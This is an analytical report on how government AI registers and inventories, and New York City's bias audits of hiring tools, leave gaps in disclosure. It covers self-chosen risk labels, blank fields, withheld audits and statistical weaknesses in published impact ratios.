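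Zou's method can only find programs that somebody has written about, so the real number of omissions is probably higher. In this case, too, the public learned more from contracts and press reports than from the inventory. California reported that none of its agencies used AI in a high-risk way, despite public controversies over several programs.

New York City agencies report their own tools under Local Law 35, which is separate from the hiring law. In August 2026 the state comptroller, Tom DiNapoli, followed up a 2023 audit. City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026) reports his finding that the city still has no complete inventory and relies on agencies to say which tools they use. Some risk assessments are also voluntary. The city replied that its latest annual report, from March 2026, documented a record number of tools, but a record number does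 not show that the list is complete. The city council has also required a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability to examine agencies' tools and set up a complaints process. The office was due by June 2026, but by late summer City Hall had announced little beyond setting aside six posts for it.

### Fields that the forms leave out

Once a system is on a list, the design of the form limits what anyone can learn about it. Das and Guha collected 8,368 records covering 72 countries and sorted the registers' many columns into 23 comparable fields. They call a missing field a "structural omission" and an empty one a "reporting omission". Their comparison of forms takes in 14 national registers and two international collections:

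| Field | How many of the 16 have it |
|---|---|
| System name, responsible organisation | 16 |
| Type of technology | 15 |
| Description, stage of development or use | 14 |
| Risks | 2 (Netherlands, United States) |
| Legal basis | 2 (France, Netherlands) |
| External evaluation | 2 (France, United States) |
| How to appeal | 1 (United States) |

Registers usually give the name of the software and the office that runs it. Only the United States form has a field for how to challenge a result, which someone who has lost a benefit would probably want to know. The letter refusing a claim may explain this, so a missing field does not prove that the claimant has no remedy. But it makes the register less useful to claimants, and to lawyers or journalists who want to compare how agencies handle complaints.

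The omissions are a matter of choice. Peljto and colleagues describe a standard that Eurocities, a network of European cities, has drawn up for its members' registers. It covers objection procedures, performance monitoring and how staff can intervene, and it requires a separate description of the training data. The Dutch national standard has a single free-text field for data, where officials need not distinguish training data from the data the system now processes. A fully completed Dutch entry could therefore contain nothing about whether a model learned from biased records. However, use of the Eurocities standard is voluntary, and even its "required" fields depend on a city's willingness to fill them in.

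Registers with more fields also tend to be less complete. The US inventory covered 21 of the 23 fields, more than any other, and had the lowest average completion rate, at 54.9%. Argentina's register covered five fields and was 100% complete. A ranking by completeness would place Argentina above the US, even though a half-filled US entry can contain more information than a full Argentine one.

A government can also drop questions later. US federal agencies must list their uses of AI under an executive order and an act of Congress, and the White House Office of Management and Budget publishes the combined inventory. In *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, Das, Vashistha and colleagues (2026) found that the inventory grew from 710 entries in 2023 to 2,133 in 2024 and 3,611 in 2025. The number of fields rose from 10 to 62, then fell to 36.

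The questions that OMB removed for 2025 included two that bear directly on oversight: whether documentation of the system, such as its performance figures, was available for review, and whether the AI could act without direct human involvement. In 2024, only 17.2% of entries reported complete documentation. OMB also moved common commercial AI products into a separate file, where each agency reports once for the whole organisation. In that file, 37 of 45 agencies named Microsoft Copilot, but the file doesn't show what any office uses it for, what data goes in or who checks the output.

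### How a self-chosen label decides what an agency must disclose

Most questions about safeguards on the US form apply only to some entries, depending on a label that the agency chooses itself. In 2024 agencies had to mark a use of AI as "rights-impacting" or "safety-impacting" if its output was a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. For 2025 OMB merged these into one category, "high-impact", with much the same definition. Agencies must answer questions about testing, monitoring, operator training and appeals for each system they label high-impact. If an agency decides that a system looks high-impact but is not, it must give a written reason instead. If it marks the system simply as "not high-impact", it doesn't have to answer those questions or give a reason.

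One entry shows what this can do. The Department of Justice uses LexisNexis Accurint, a commercial service for searching records about people.

1. In 2024 the department labelled Accurint rights-impacting. It therefore had to say whether it had carried out an impact assessment, and it left that question blank. Anyone who knew the rules could see that an answer was due.
2. In 2025 the department described the tool's outputs exactly as before but changed the label to "presumed high-impact, but not high-impact".
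3. The new label called for a written reason. The department gave one sentence, which restated the official definition and said that Accurint did not meet it. It used the same sentence for all 32 of its entries with this label.
4. Because of the label, the question about an impact assessment no longer applied. The blank stopped being a failure to answer, though the department had disclosed nothing new about the tool or its safeguards.

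If the department had gone further and chosen "not high-impact", it would not have owed even the sentence.

Das and colleagues could trace 272 uses that agencies had classed as rights- or safety-impacting in 2024 and reported again in 2025. Of these, 228 became high-impact and 44, about one in six, left the closely reported group. Sixteen of the 44 went to the category that needs a written reason. The other 28 went straight to "not high-impact". The rules require the least explanation for this change, even though it removes the most scrutiny, and agencies gave no explanation for 18 of the 28.

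Most uses kept an equivalent label, and some of the 44 may well deserve their new one. An agency may have narrowed its use of a tool, or may have been too cautious the first time. US Customs and Border Protection, for instance, justified its label for face matching at airline check-in by saying that travellers can decline it, which is at least a reason a critic could dispute. But an outsider cannot tell a correction from an evasion without a reason specific to the system, and the 109 written reasons in the 2025 inventory contained only 69 different texts.

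Two agencies also classified the same tool differently. PATTERN, which scores how likely a prisoner is to reoffend, appeared twice in the inventory in 2025. The Office of Justice Programs classed it as high-impact, but the Federal Bureau of Prisons did not.

The Netherlands Court of Audit had seen the same incentive two years earlier. The AI Act places strict duties on high-risk systems and none on minimal-risk ones, which the auditors thought might encourage organisations to choose the lower rating. Of the 287 systems in use or under development, organisations rated 30 as high-risk and 155 as minimal. Of three organisations that used AI to compare fingerprints, one rated it minimal risk, one limited and one high. They may have used it for different purposes, and a system's rating under the Act depends on how the software is used. One organisation said its ratings were provisional and it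 expected several to change. A change of rating is one possible reason the six high-risk systems disappeared from the education ministry's backlog.

### Blank answers

Germany has the clearest example of entries with empty fields. It has no single national register, so Peljto and colleagues examined the two main platforms that publish information about AI systems. The Marktplatz der KI-Möglichkeiten describes itself as the central transparency register for the federal administration. Listing is voluntary, and 115 active systems were listed in May 2026. The form has fields for data protection impact assessments, but these were empty for every system they analysed, with no reason given. They found no information on risk on the second platform, Plattform Lernende Systeme. This is less surprising, because that platform mainly promotes research and innovation and was not meant as a register of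 government systems.

Dutch entries are fuller. Das and Guha found that most of them had about 84% of the available fields filled in. The interior ministry checks each entry before it goes online, although some fields are optional. But Nieuwenhuizen found that only 5% of entries included a fundamental rights assessment. Often there may be no assessment to publish. The bodies in the Court of Audit's survey could confirm a risk assessment for only 132 of their 287 current systems, and they had made none for a third of the high-risk ones. A blank field is informative if readers can tell that no assessment was made, rather than that an official failed to fill in the form. Entries published without an assessment having been made also count against the idea that registration makes officials think about risk, at least in those cases. The interior ministry has asked the government's internal audit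 service to examine whether entries are readable, complete and in the right risk category.

Whether an entry in the US inventory includes an answer depends heavily on the agency. Das and colleagues compared 485 uses for which agencies had to say, in both 2024 and 2025, whether the system used personally identifiable information. Agencies added 102 missing answers and dropped 90 they had given before. The Department of Justice accounted for 100 of the added answers, and the Department of Veterans Affairs for 76 of the dropped ones. These changes probably reflect how each department handles its paperwork more than changes in 180 or so separate systems.

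Readers can still lose important information, as they did with the VA's Care Assessment Needs Score. In 2024 the department reported that the system drew on patients' diagnoses, laboratory results, medications and social history, and that its features included race or ethnicity, sex, age and socioeconomic status. A researcher could have started asking about bias from that entry alone. In the 2025 entry, the VA left the questions about data, demographic variables and personal information blank and did not indicate that the system had changed. OMB's inventory has no permanent identifier for each system, so a reader would first have to work out that the two entries describe the same one.

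Blanks are also common in the part of the form for high-impact systems, where agencies must give the most detail. In 2025, agencies left the question about potential impacts blank for 102 (44.9%) of the deployed high-impact systems, and the VA accounted for 94 of the 102. Only 18.1% of high-impact entries reported that the agency had established training for the system's operators. Other parts of the form improved; for example, the share of blank answers about who had developed a system fell from about one in five to under 3%.

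A completed field may still contain little information. The Department of Homeland Security wrote that the potential impacts of a résumé-screening tool already in use "will be identified during AI Impact Assessment". In many entries, the Justice Department answered every question about safeguards by saying that the person in charge had relied on the department's AI governance practices. These responses would count as full answers in an automatic tally of completed fields.

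Agencies can also replace a good entry with a worse one. The Department of Homeland Security uses its Hurricane Score in case management, and an inaccurate score can lead to stricter or looser requirements for an individual. In 2024 the department listed false positives and bias as risks and described an established process for contesting a result. In 2025 it listed only false positives, stated that the law precluded an appeal, and dropped country of origin from the list of demographic features. It explained none of these changes, and someone who read only the 2025 inventory would not know there had been an earlier version.

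Both departments revised their records in 2026, after OMB published the combined inventory. Homeland Security retired the Hurricane Score and three other uses in July. The VA answered the outstanding risk-management questions for most of its systems after an April deadline. It moved the rest into categories where those questions were no longer required.

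## How many New York employers published an audit

About four months after New York City began enforcing its hiring law, researchers looked for bias audits from 391 employers and found 18. SHRM, the professional association for human resources managers, took this as a sign that employers were largely ignoring the law. The researchers were more cautious, because an outsider can't tell how many employers should have published an audit.

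### The search of 391 employers

In *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright of Cornell University and colleagues investigated what an ordinary applicant could find. They compiled a list of employers that had recently hired Cornell graduates, the country's 100 top-ranked internship providers, and employers found in their own pilot study. They removed companies that had no US presence or were based far from New York, then randomly selected 391 of the remaining 511. The sample leans toward professional jobs, so the results may not hold for shops or warehouses.

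Including employers from the pilot study probably inflated the number of audits found. Within a month of the law taking effect, the researchers had found audits from 14 employers, and they included those employers in the pool they sampled from. If the random draw picked them at the same rate as everyone else, about 11 of the 391 employers in the sample were ones whose audits the researchers had already seen. A simple random sample of New York employers would probably have produced fewer than 18 audits.

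The searches were carried out between 24 October and 9 November 2023 by 155 students from a large Cornell class, who received extra credit. After an hour's training, they spent up to 30 minutes per employer searching its website and its LinkedIn and Indeed profiles, as a determined applicant might. They recorded anything that might be an audit or a notice to applicants, and the researchers then removed the false positives. The students did not apply for any jobs, so they could not see notices that employers send only to applicants.

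| Employers | Number searched | Audits found | Notices found |
|---|---|---|---|
| With open jobs in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without open jobs there at the time | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had published both an audit summary and a notice that met the law's requirements as the researchers understood them. A missing notice is easier to excuse than a missing audit, because an employer may email the notice to candidates but must publish the audit summary.

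Other early counts were also low. For *NYC AI Audit Law*, a Cybersecurity Law Report article, Fleischer-Black checked the city's 20 largest employers and the companies that auditors named as clients, and had found audits from five companies by September 2023. A year later, a crowd-sourced tracker listed 25 companies, two of which had since taken down their reports, according to Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024).

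The latest systematic search, by Gerchick and colleagues, ran until November 2024 and found audits for about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. No comparable count for 2025 or 2026 appears to exist. The city reviewed only 32 companies, and the State Comptroller criticised the city's compliance reviews as inaccurate in a December 2025 audit, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Cornell figures cover the law's first months, so more employers may have published audits since.

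### What a job seeker had to do

The students clicked through an average of 17 pages looking for a notice and 19 looking for an audit, and often reached the half-hour limit for an employer without finding either. Employers that published the documents put them in a website's footer, a careers FAQ, a drop-down menu or a downloadable PDF. An applicant who spent half an hour on each employer would need ten hours to check 20 of them.

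Large companies also publish many documents that look similar, such as privacy notices, diversity reports, financial audits and studies of pay gaps. Of the documents that students flagged as possible bias audits, only 31% were real. Some apparent notices were statements that the company did not use automated tools or did not rely on them alone. One employer published an audit under a long disclaimer in which it argued that the law didn't cover its tool.

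Even trained searchers missed some audits. Consumer Reports, a partner in the study, later wrote to the employers, and two replied with audits that the team had not seen. Employers that did not answer may also have audits that the team missed.

### Why 18 of 391 is not a compliance rate

The compliance rate can't be calculated because nobody outside the companies knows how many of the 391 employers use a tool that the law covers. The 18 audits would mean 4.6% compliance if all 391 used one, but 46% if only 39 did.

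The indirect evidence is too weak to establish what share of the employers covered by the law published an audit. Fleischer-Black cites studies in which about 75% of large companies use automated hiring tools. At that rate, 293 of the 391 employers in the sample would use them, and 18 audits would be about 6%, but many of those tools may fall outside the law's definition. Answers to the follow-up survey suggest a much higher share. Of the 26 employers that completed it, 23 said the law did not apply to them. If the 26 were typical, the law would cover about 45 of the 391, and 18 audits would be 40%. But only about 7% of the employers contacted completed the survey, and each was judging for itself whether the law applied.

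Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance". An outsider finds no audit and cannot tell whether the employer broke the law, because the outsider doesn't know whether the law applied. The term describes what the public knows, not how the employer behaved. They list seven possible explanations for an empty search, which differ a good deal in their legal meaning:

| Why a search might find nothing | Did the employer break the law? |
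|---|---|
| It uses no automated hiring tool | No |
| It uses one but has never heard of the law | Yes, if the law covers the tool |
| It has decided that its tool is outside the law | Only if it is wrong |
| It accepts that the law applies but is still looking for an auditor | Yes, if it is already using the tool |
| It had an audit done and kept the results private | Yes, if it is using the tool |
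| It sends applicants the notice by email or post | No, but this explains only a missing notice |
| It put the documents somewhere hard to find | Possibly, since the rules require a conspicuous place |

Some employers seem to have withheld audits. Several auditors told interviewers that clients had paid for an audit of a covered system and then declined to publish it. Another employer took its audit down before the students began searching. An archived copy shows impact ratios below 0.8 for two demographic groups. The employer did not reply to the researchers, and it may have removed the audit because it had stopped using the tool in New York.

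The published results also look selective. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, although auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold. We would expect this pattern if employers published good results and kept bad ones private, but it doesn't show how many audits are missing.

The 18 is a poor measure even of how many covered employers complied, because a cautious employer may publish an audit that the law does not require. The employer with the disclaimer believed it was doing this.

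Employers could supply the missing denominator, although some may not know the answer. In November 2026, more than three years after enforcement began, WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies to list their automated employment decision tools in anticipation of tougher enforcement.

### How the definition narrowed

The number of employers required to publish an audit is unknown, mainly because the law's coverage depends on how much an employer relies on a tool. The 2020 version of the bill placed the audit duty on the companies that sold the software, so the duty would not have varied with the buyer. The final law placed it on employers, partly because the city has no power over software firms based elsewhere. Two employers can now use identical software but have different obligations, so an applicant may be protected by the law at one and not the other.

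Campaigners thought even the 2020 definition was too narrow. Cahn (2020), testifying for the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, urged the council to "dramatically expand" it. The New York Civil Liberties Union opposed the bill as drafted, warning that it would "give cover to vendors" selling discriminatory systems (NYCLU 2020).

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, but does not say how much assistance is substantial. The exemption makes this harder to work out because it applies only to tools that do not "support" a decision. Software that supports a recruiter's judgment without substantially assisting it therefore fits neither the definition nor the exemption.

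DCWP had to fill the gap. After comments on a first draft, it published a second in December 2022, in its *Notice of Public Hearing and Opportunity to Comment on Proposed Rules*, and said it had changed the definition "to ensure it is focused". The second draft contained the three-part test, which a tool meets only if its output is the sole factor, outweighs every other factor, or overrides the other factors.

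*Auditing Work*, by Lara Groves and colleagues, analyses the 46 public comments on that draft. The commenters included 13 civil society organisations, seven software developers, six employment law firms, four audit firms and three hiring platforms. Labour unions were barely represented. Vendors and platforms generally thought the law too broad and burdensome. Civil society groups often asked DCWP to remove the "substantially assist" condition, because employers could use it to declare themselves exempt, while industry commenters wanted to keep it. Some of the researchers behind the analysis had submitted comments themselves, so they were not neutral.

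One platform also wanted to replace the independent auditor with an internal team. In comments on DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* (2023), Mike Fetzer asked the agency to adopt the federal definition of artificial intelligence and strike "statistical modelling" and "data analytics" from the law. NYU Langone Health, a hospital system, asked DCWP to consider exempting healthcare. It had received 368,536 applications for 12,796 positions in a year, and objected to waiting ten business days after giving notice before it could use a tool to process applications.

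DCWP's final rules of April 2023 kept the three-part test unchanged but widened the definition of the software. The December draft had covered only software whose developers refined it through cross-validation or separate training and testing data, which are standard ways to check a model on examples it has not learned from. The final rules dropped this condition. The agency thus partly accepted critics' position on which software the law covers, but sided with industry on which uses it covers. The decision on uses probably mattered more, because an employer can change how it uses a tool, or how it describes that use, without replacing the software.

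*Auditing Work*, citing its interviewees, calls the "substantially assist" language a "last-minute addition". The phrase was in the law that the council passed in November 2021, well before DCWP proposed any rules. Interviewees who knew about the drafting said vendors and large employers lobbied to weaken the definition. If that lobbying produced the phrase, it swayed the council before DCWP adopted its narrow reading.

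The narrow reading seems to have reduced the number of audits. Paul White, an auditor at Resolution Economics, told Fleischer-Black that several clients put their audits aside after the final rules came out, because they thought their recruiters were involved enough to put them outside the law's scope. The December draft had included the same test, so these clients may have been waiting to see whether the final rules would keep it.

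### How an employer decides that it is exempt

Suppose an employer deciding whom to advance gives a software score 45% of the weight and a manager's interview the other 55%. The score is not the heaviest factor, so the employer does not need an audit unless it uses the score to overrule the manager. If the manager instead gives separate marks for knowledge and communication, worth 27.5% each, the score becomes the heaviest factor and the employer needs an audit, even though the score's weight is still 45%.

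Employers that assign no explicit weights have even more discretion. A recruiter who sees a score next to a résumé may not know whether the score or the résumé was decisive. The employer decides that for itself, and applicants have no formal way to challenge the decision.

Human review can be a lawful reason not to publish an audit. Jey Kumarasamy, a lawyer at Luminos Law, told Fleischer-Black that many companies were "reasonably" taking the view that their tools helped them handle large numbers of applications without outweighing other factors. DCWP chose a test that excludes such employers, so they are not evading the law if their description is accurate.

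The argument is less convincing for applicants whom no human considers. If software ranks 500 applicants and a recruiter reads only the top 30, the software alone has rejected the other 470, even if the recruiter may weigh many things in choosing among the 30. Kumarasamy acknowledged that recruiters often do not review the lowest-ranked applications. K.C. Halm of the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine thought that such an employer was arguably relying on the software's output alone, which would make it subject to the law. Lawyers were unsure how many applications a tool could discard before the law applied, or how many automatic knockout questions, such as whether an applicant holds a required certificate, an employer could combine before it needed an audit.

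On some points the rules were clearer than employers' advisers suggested. Halm asked whether the law covered only final selections, although DCWP counts early screening too. SHRM's article described the law as covering only tools used without any human oversight, but a tool whose score carries the most weight is covered however many people review its output. James Sherer, a lawyer at BakerHostetler, said some companies may also have reasoned that they needed to show results only to active candidates. That is hard to defend, because the law requires a summary that is "publicly available".

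### Why an employer might prefer not to publish

Employers that accept the law applies to them may still fear that publishing an audit will help someone sue them. Wright and colleagues put the maximum city penalty at $547,500 a year, or $1,500 a day, and note that a federal or private discrimination case can cost much more. Amanda Blair of the law firm Fisher Phillips told SHRM that some employers preferred to wait until the city began seriously enforcing the law and they knew how it would interpret the rules.

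Employers also worry that readers will mistake chance for bias. The insurer The Hartford published audits for two jobs with 140 and 136 applications. For groups with fewer than ten applicants, some ratios were as low as 0.33. In groups that small, one or two decisions can change a ratio greatly, and the audit warned that such figures "may be volatile or meaningless". This is a good reason to explain the numbers or pool more data, but covered employers still have to publish.

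Employers can avoid both the audit and the legal risk by giving up the tool. One company in the Cornell survey had stopped using automated tools for jobs in New York City but still used them elsewhere. Michael Schulman, a lawyer at Morrison & Foerster, told Columbia News Service that some employers had stopped using AI in hiring altogether, and that some of his clients feared they would reach fewer diverse candidates as a result. An employer that has dropped its tools does not have to publish an audit, so applicants cannot tell from its careers page whether it has stopped using them or is hiding a bad audit.

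## What the published bias audits measure and what they miss

A published bias audit may not show an applicant whether an employer's software puts people like her at a disadvantage for a particular job. Its impact ratios may combine many jobs or come largely from other employers' applicants. In some audits, the figures do not describe real applicants.

### How researchers found 116 audits

The law does not require employers to file their audits with the city, so Gerchick and colleagues had to search for them. From July 2023, their team of six spent hundreds of hours on careers pages, job descriptions, privacy policies and auditors' websites. They learned which phrases auditors tend to use and searched for those, and a report on one auditor's site sometimes led them to several more. By early November 2024, they had found 44 reports, posted by 31 employers and vendors.

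A report can cover several tools or jobs, so the team counted the results for each tool and position as a separate audit. This gave 116 audits, none of which covered promotion alone. Eleven auditors produced them. Three firms, Holistic AI, DCI Consulting Group and BABL AI, accounted for a little over half the reports, so the practices of a few auditors shape the overall figures. An employer that audited many jobs separately also has more weight in any percentage of audits than one that grouped its jobs together.

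Employers and auditors often posted each year's audit at the same web address as the last one, so the earlier results disappeared unless somebody had archived them. One report went offline after researchers had copied its figures but before they had checked them, so they excluded it.

The law requires a new audit every year that a tool stays in use, but the team found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. The other 12 organisations may have stopped using the tool, skipped the audit or posted it somewhere the team did not look. Some of the 2024 reports also appeared to use data from the same period as the 2023 reports.

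Many audits also lacked basic facts. In 86% of them, the team could not find the date the employer began using the tool, although the law requires it. In 62%, the team could not work out which job the tool was for, a detail the law does not explicitly require.

### How often a ratio fell below 0.8

The published results look reassuring or worrying depending on what one counts:

| What is counted | Result |
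|---|---|
| Audits | 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8 |
| Group-level results, such as one tool's ratios by race | 23% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8 |
| Single impact ratios, in the earlier and smaller *Null Compliance* sample | 96% were above 0.8 |

The first and last rows can both be true, although they seem to conflict, so a vendor could accurately quote the 96% and a critic the 53%. An audit that follows the city's categories compares two sexes, seven racial and ethnic groups, and the fourteen combinations of the two, which makes 23 ratios. Three of these equal 1 because the best-performing group in each breakdown is compared with itself. If each of the other 20 had an independent 4% chance of falling below 0.8, about 56% of audits would contain at least one low ratio. Real ratios are not independent and many audits leave out small groups, so this is only a check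 that the figures are compatible.

All the low ratios came from breakdowns by race, or by race and sex together, and none from breakdowns by sex alone. In 41% of the group-level results with a low ratio, a non-White group advanced or scored well at less than four-fifths of the White rate. In the rest, the group that did badly and the group that did best varied from audit to audit with no clear pattern. This variation could come from chance in small groups or from tools with different biases.

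About half the published audits contained a figure that a lawyer building a case against the employer might notice, which is some evidence that employers don't publish only flattering audits. They may still have kept the worst ones private.

### Whose applicants the figures describe

Three-quarters of the reports used historical data. Another 16% used test data, and for the remaining 9% the team could not tell.

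Even historical data may come mostly from employers other than the one that posts it, because employers may pool their records. Suppose an employer contributes 100 men and 100 women to a pool of 20,000 applicants, and its tool advances 50 of the men but only 25 of the women. If every other employer in the pool advances half of each sex, the pooled ratio for women is 0.995, but this employer's is 0.5. Employers also set different cut-offs for the same software, which pooled figures hide. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer whose website they were reading.

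They also found what they call "silent duplicates", identical results that appeared more than once without explanation. Reports posted by JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington on tools made by HireVue, a video-interview company, seemed to include results from the same underlying analyses, all carried out by DCI Consulting Group. Pooling data across employers would be lawful and could explain the duplicates, but an applicant who compared two of these employers might count the same evidence twice.

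Two audits that used test data provide no evidence about how the tools treat applicants. In one, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Random scores don't differ between groups on average, so the ratios will tend towards 1 however the real tool behaves. The other audit used test data in which every group had exactly the same selection rate.

Test data can be useful if an auditor runs realistic applications through the real software, but the city's rules do not require that. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules also do not specify which statistical test or model to use in determining whether an employer has too few real records. An employer with thousands of records may still rely on invented applicants if it never asked the real ones for their race or sex.

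The rules also don't say where the records must come from or how recent they must be. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) suspected that the applicants in some published audits were not from New York, based on the population breakdowns. They work for Eticas, which sells audits and compliance software, and they want the city to require data from the last 12 months of hiring relevant to New York.

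### Ratios that should be impossible

By the city's definition, no impact ratio can exceed 1, because the auditor divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. Yet 54% of the audits had at least one ratio above 1. All but one of these were DCI's audits of HireVue tools. Because of how DCI combined the data, the comparison group in those audits did not always have the highest rate. In the remaining audit, the auditor seems to have ruled out any group that made up less than 2% of the data as the comparison group.

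There is a statistical reason to replace a very small reference group with a larger one, but doing so can change the result a great deal. For example, if 3 of 4 Pacific Islander applicants advance, along with 50% of White applicants and 45% of Black applicants, the city's definition makes Pacific Islanders the reference group, and the ratio for Black applicants is 0.60 (45% divided by 75%). If the auditor uses White applicants as the reference group instead, the ratio is 0.90 for Black applicants and 1.5 for Pacific Islanders. A reader who sees only the ratios would draw opposite conclusions about the same tool, depending on which reference group the auditor used.

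An auditor interviewed for *Auditing Work* thought New York's formula destroyed the statistical validity of the test and made cherry-picking easier, because it sets the comparison group after the data have been examined. Analysts of adverse impact have traditionally chosen which groups to compare beforehand.

Auditors may leave out any category that makes up less than 2% of the data. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino compared this threshold with census figures and found that women of two or more races make up 1.83% of New York's population and Native American women 0.11%, so even a representative pool of applicants could produce an audit with no ratio for either group. They want the city to abolish the exclusion. Audits would then include ratios for these groups, but a ratio based on a handful of people may mean very little.

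### Applicants of unknown race or sex

In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Several audits had more applicants in the "unknown" category than in all the known groups together. Leaving these applicants out of the ratios is harmless if they fared much like everyone else. An outsider can't check whether they did, but can calculate how much including them could change the ratios.

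Suppose the tool advanced *s* of a group's *n* known applicants, and *x* more applicants did not state their group. If *k* of those *x* people belong to the group and the tool advanced *j* of them, the group's true selection rate is (*s* + *j*) ÷ (*n* + *k*). This is lowest if all *x* belong to the group and none advanced. It is highest if all *x* belong to it and every one advanced. So the true rate must lie between these limits:

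*s* ÷ (*n* + *x*) ≤ true selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) ÷ (*n* + *x*)

Gerchick and colleagues calculated a range for the impact ratio by dividing both limits by the published rate of the best-performing group, which they held fixed.

Take a tool that advances 45 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men. The published ratio for women is 0.90, comfortably above four-fifths. Now add 60 applicants who did not state their sex:

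| | Women's selection rate | Women's impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Published | 45 ÷ 100 = 0.45 | 0.90 |
| All 60 are women and none advanced | 45 ÷ 160 = 0.28 | 0.56 |
| All 60 are women and all advanced | 105 ÷ 160 = 0.66 | 1.31 |

In the last row, women become the best-performing group, so men would have a ratio of about 0.76, below the four-fifths line.

Neither extreme is likely. The low figure requires that everyone who skipped the question was a woman and that the tool rejected all of them, even though it advanced nearly half of the other women. The team also tried the milder assumption that the unknown applicants divide between the groups in the same proportions as the known ones. In the example, 30 of the 60 unknown applicants would then be women, and the women's ratio would be between 0.69 and 1.15, depending on how many of those 30 advanced.

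In the audits that reported how many applicants had unknown demographics, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 under the extreme assumption and 28% under the milder one. Both percentages include ratios that were already below 0.8 as published. The team preferred the extreme assumption because it assumes least, and because earlier research suggested that people who withhold demographic information are unlikely to be a cross-section of all applicants. A low bound shows only that the audit cannot rule out bias. For the smallest groups, such as Native Hawaiians, a few applicants with unknown demographics make almost any ratio possible.

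Employers could easily remove some of this doubt, because they know how many of the unknown applicants advanced. Gerchick and colleagues want auditors to publish that number. If 28 of the 60 had advanced and all 60 were women, the women's ratio would be 0.91. The result could still be bad in theory, if the rejected applicants among the 60 were all women and the successful ones all men, but readers would know that the tool had not rejected everyone who skipped the question.

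Some auditors made up for missing demographic data in ways that the rules forbid. Interviewees in *Auditing Work* said that auditors often inferred race, ethnicity and sex from applicants' names. One client had no data on sex and assumed an even split, because the national population is about half female.

### What the median hides

Audits of scoring tools are also limited because they compare groups only at the median score. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the scoring rates are equal and the women's impact ratio is 1. But if the employer hires only the 20 top scorers, all 20 could be men. The audit would be correct but would not show this difference in hiring, which is what matters to the applicants.

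Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023) warned about this in *Local Law 144: A Critical Analysis of Regression Metrics*, before enforcement began. They worked at Holistic AI, an auditing company that later produced about a fifth of the reports in Gerchick and colleagues' sample. They thought the city's first draft, which compared groups' average scores, was even worse. Two groups can have the same average and median even when their scores are spread very differently.

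One of their theoretical examples has two groups whose scores follow bell curves centred on 50, one narrow (standard deviation 6) and one wide (standard deviation 14). About 5% of the narrow group and 24% of the wide group score above 60, so an employer with a cut-off of 60 would produce an impact ratio of about 0.2 for the narrow group. With a cut-off of 40, the wide group is disadvantaged instead, with a ratio of about 0.8. The ratio calculated at the median is exactly 1 whichever cut-off the employer uses.

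Filippi and colleagues found less dramatic differences in real scores. They obtained data on 77,460 candidates from a recruitment company that had built ten scoring models and passed anyone who scored above 50 out of 100. They compared the ratios at that cut-off with the ratios at the median, by sex and by ethnicity, which gave 20 comparisons. In three of them, some group's ratio was below 0.8 at the cut-off but not at the median, and in one it was below 0.8 at the median but not at the cut-off. In one model, candidates of two or more ethnicities had a ratio of 0.85 at the median and 0.75 at the cut-off.

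The median and the real cut-off led to the same conclusion in 16 of 20 comparisons. This test favoured the median, because a cut-off in the middle of the scale is usually close to it. If an employer interviews only the top 5%, its cut-off is much further from the median.

Filippi and colleagues suggested two replacements: the average impact ratio over every possible cut-off, and the share of possible cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. For the candidates of two or more ethnicities in that model, the second figure was 65%, from which readers could have seen that the result depended heavily on the company's choice of cut-off. They agreed that if an employer has a fixed cut-off, the auditor should use it. This is hard in a pooled audit, where each employer may have its own.

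### When good averages hide bad jobs

In June 2026, the trade press article *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reported that hiring tools could pass an audit and still discriminate. It drew on a Stanford-led study that supports the main point but is not a study of New York's audits.

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company that assesses applicants through online games. The data covered about 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers and ended in December 2022, before Local Law 144 took effect. The tool had "passed" an analysis by pymetrics' own researchers, who combined all the positions and found no gap large enough to prompt scrutiny.

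Bommasani and colleagues repeated that calculation and got the same answer. The software recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.90. Then they examined each position separately, counting it as having an adverse impact only if the ratio was below 0.8 and the gap was statistically significant. They also corrected for the number of positions they tested, since some would appear to have an adverse impact by chance.

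| | Black applicants | Asian applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Impact ratio, all positions combined | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Positions with an adverse impact | 10.6% | 5.3% |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% |
| Share of the group's applicants who applied to at least one | 30.7% | 18.5% |

Dunham gives the third row as a share of applicants, but it is a share of applications.

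Sarah Bana, one of the paper's lead researchers, explained the mechanism to Dunham with the example of a model that favours a group for warehouse jobs and disfavours it for finance jobs, so that the average looks balanced. Suppose 100 Black and 100 White people apply for each kind of job. The tool advances 60 Black and 45 White applicants for the warehouse jobs, and 30 Black and 45 White applicants for the finance jobs. Each group has 90 successes in 200 applications, so the combined ratio is 1, even though the ratio for Black applicants in finance is 0.67.

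The paper's figures suggest that most of the effect probably arose because the many positions with small gaps diluted the minority with large ones. Strong biases in opposite directions cannot have cancelled out very often, since only 0.5% of positions had an adverse impact on White applicants. Either way, a Black applicant for a position with a large gap would not have learned about that gap from the average.

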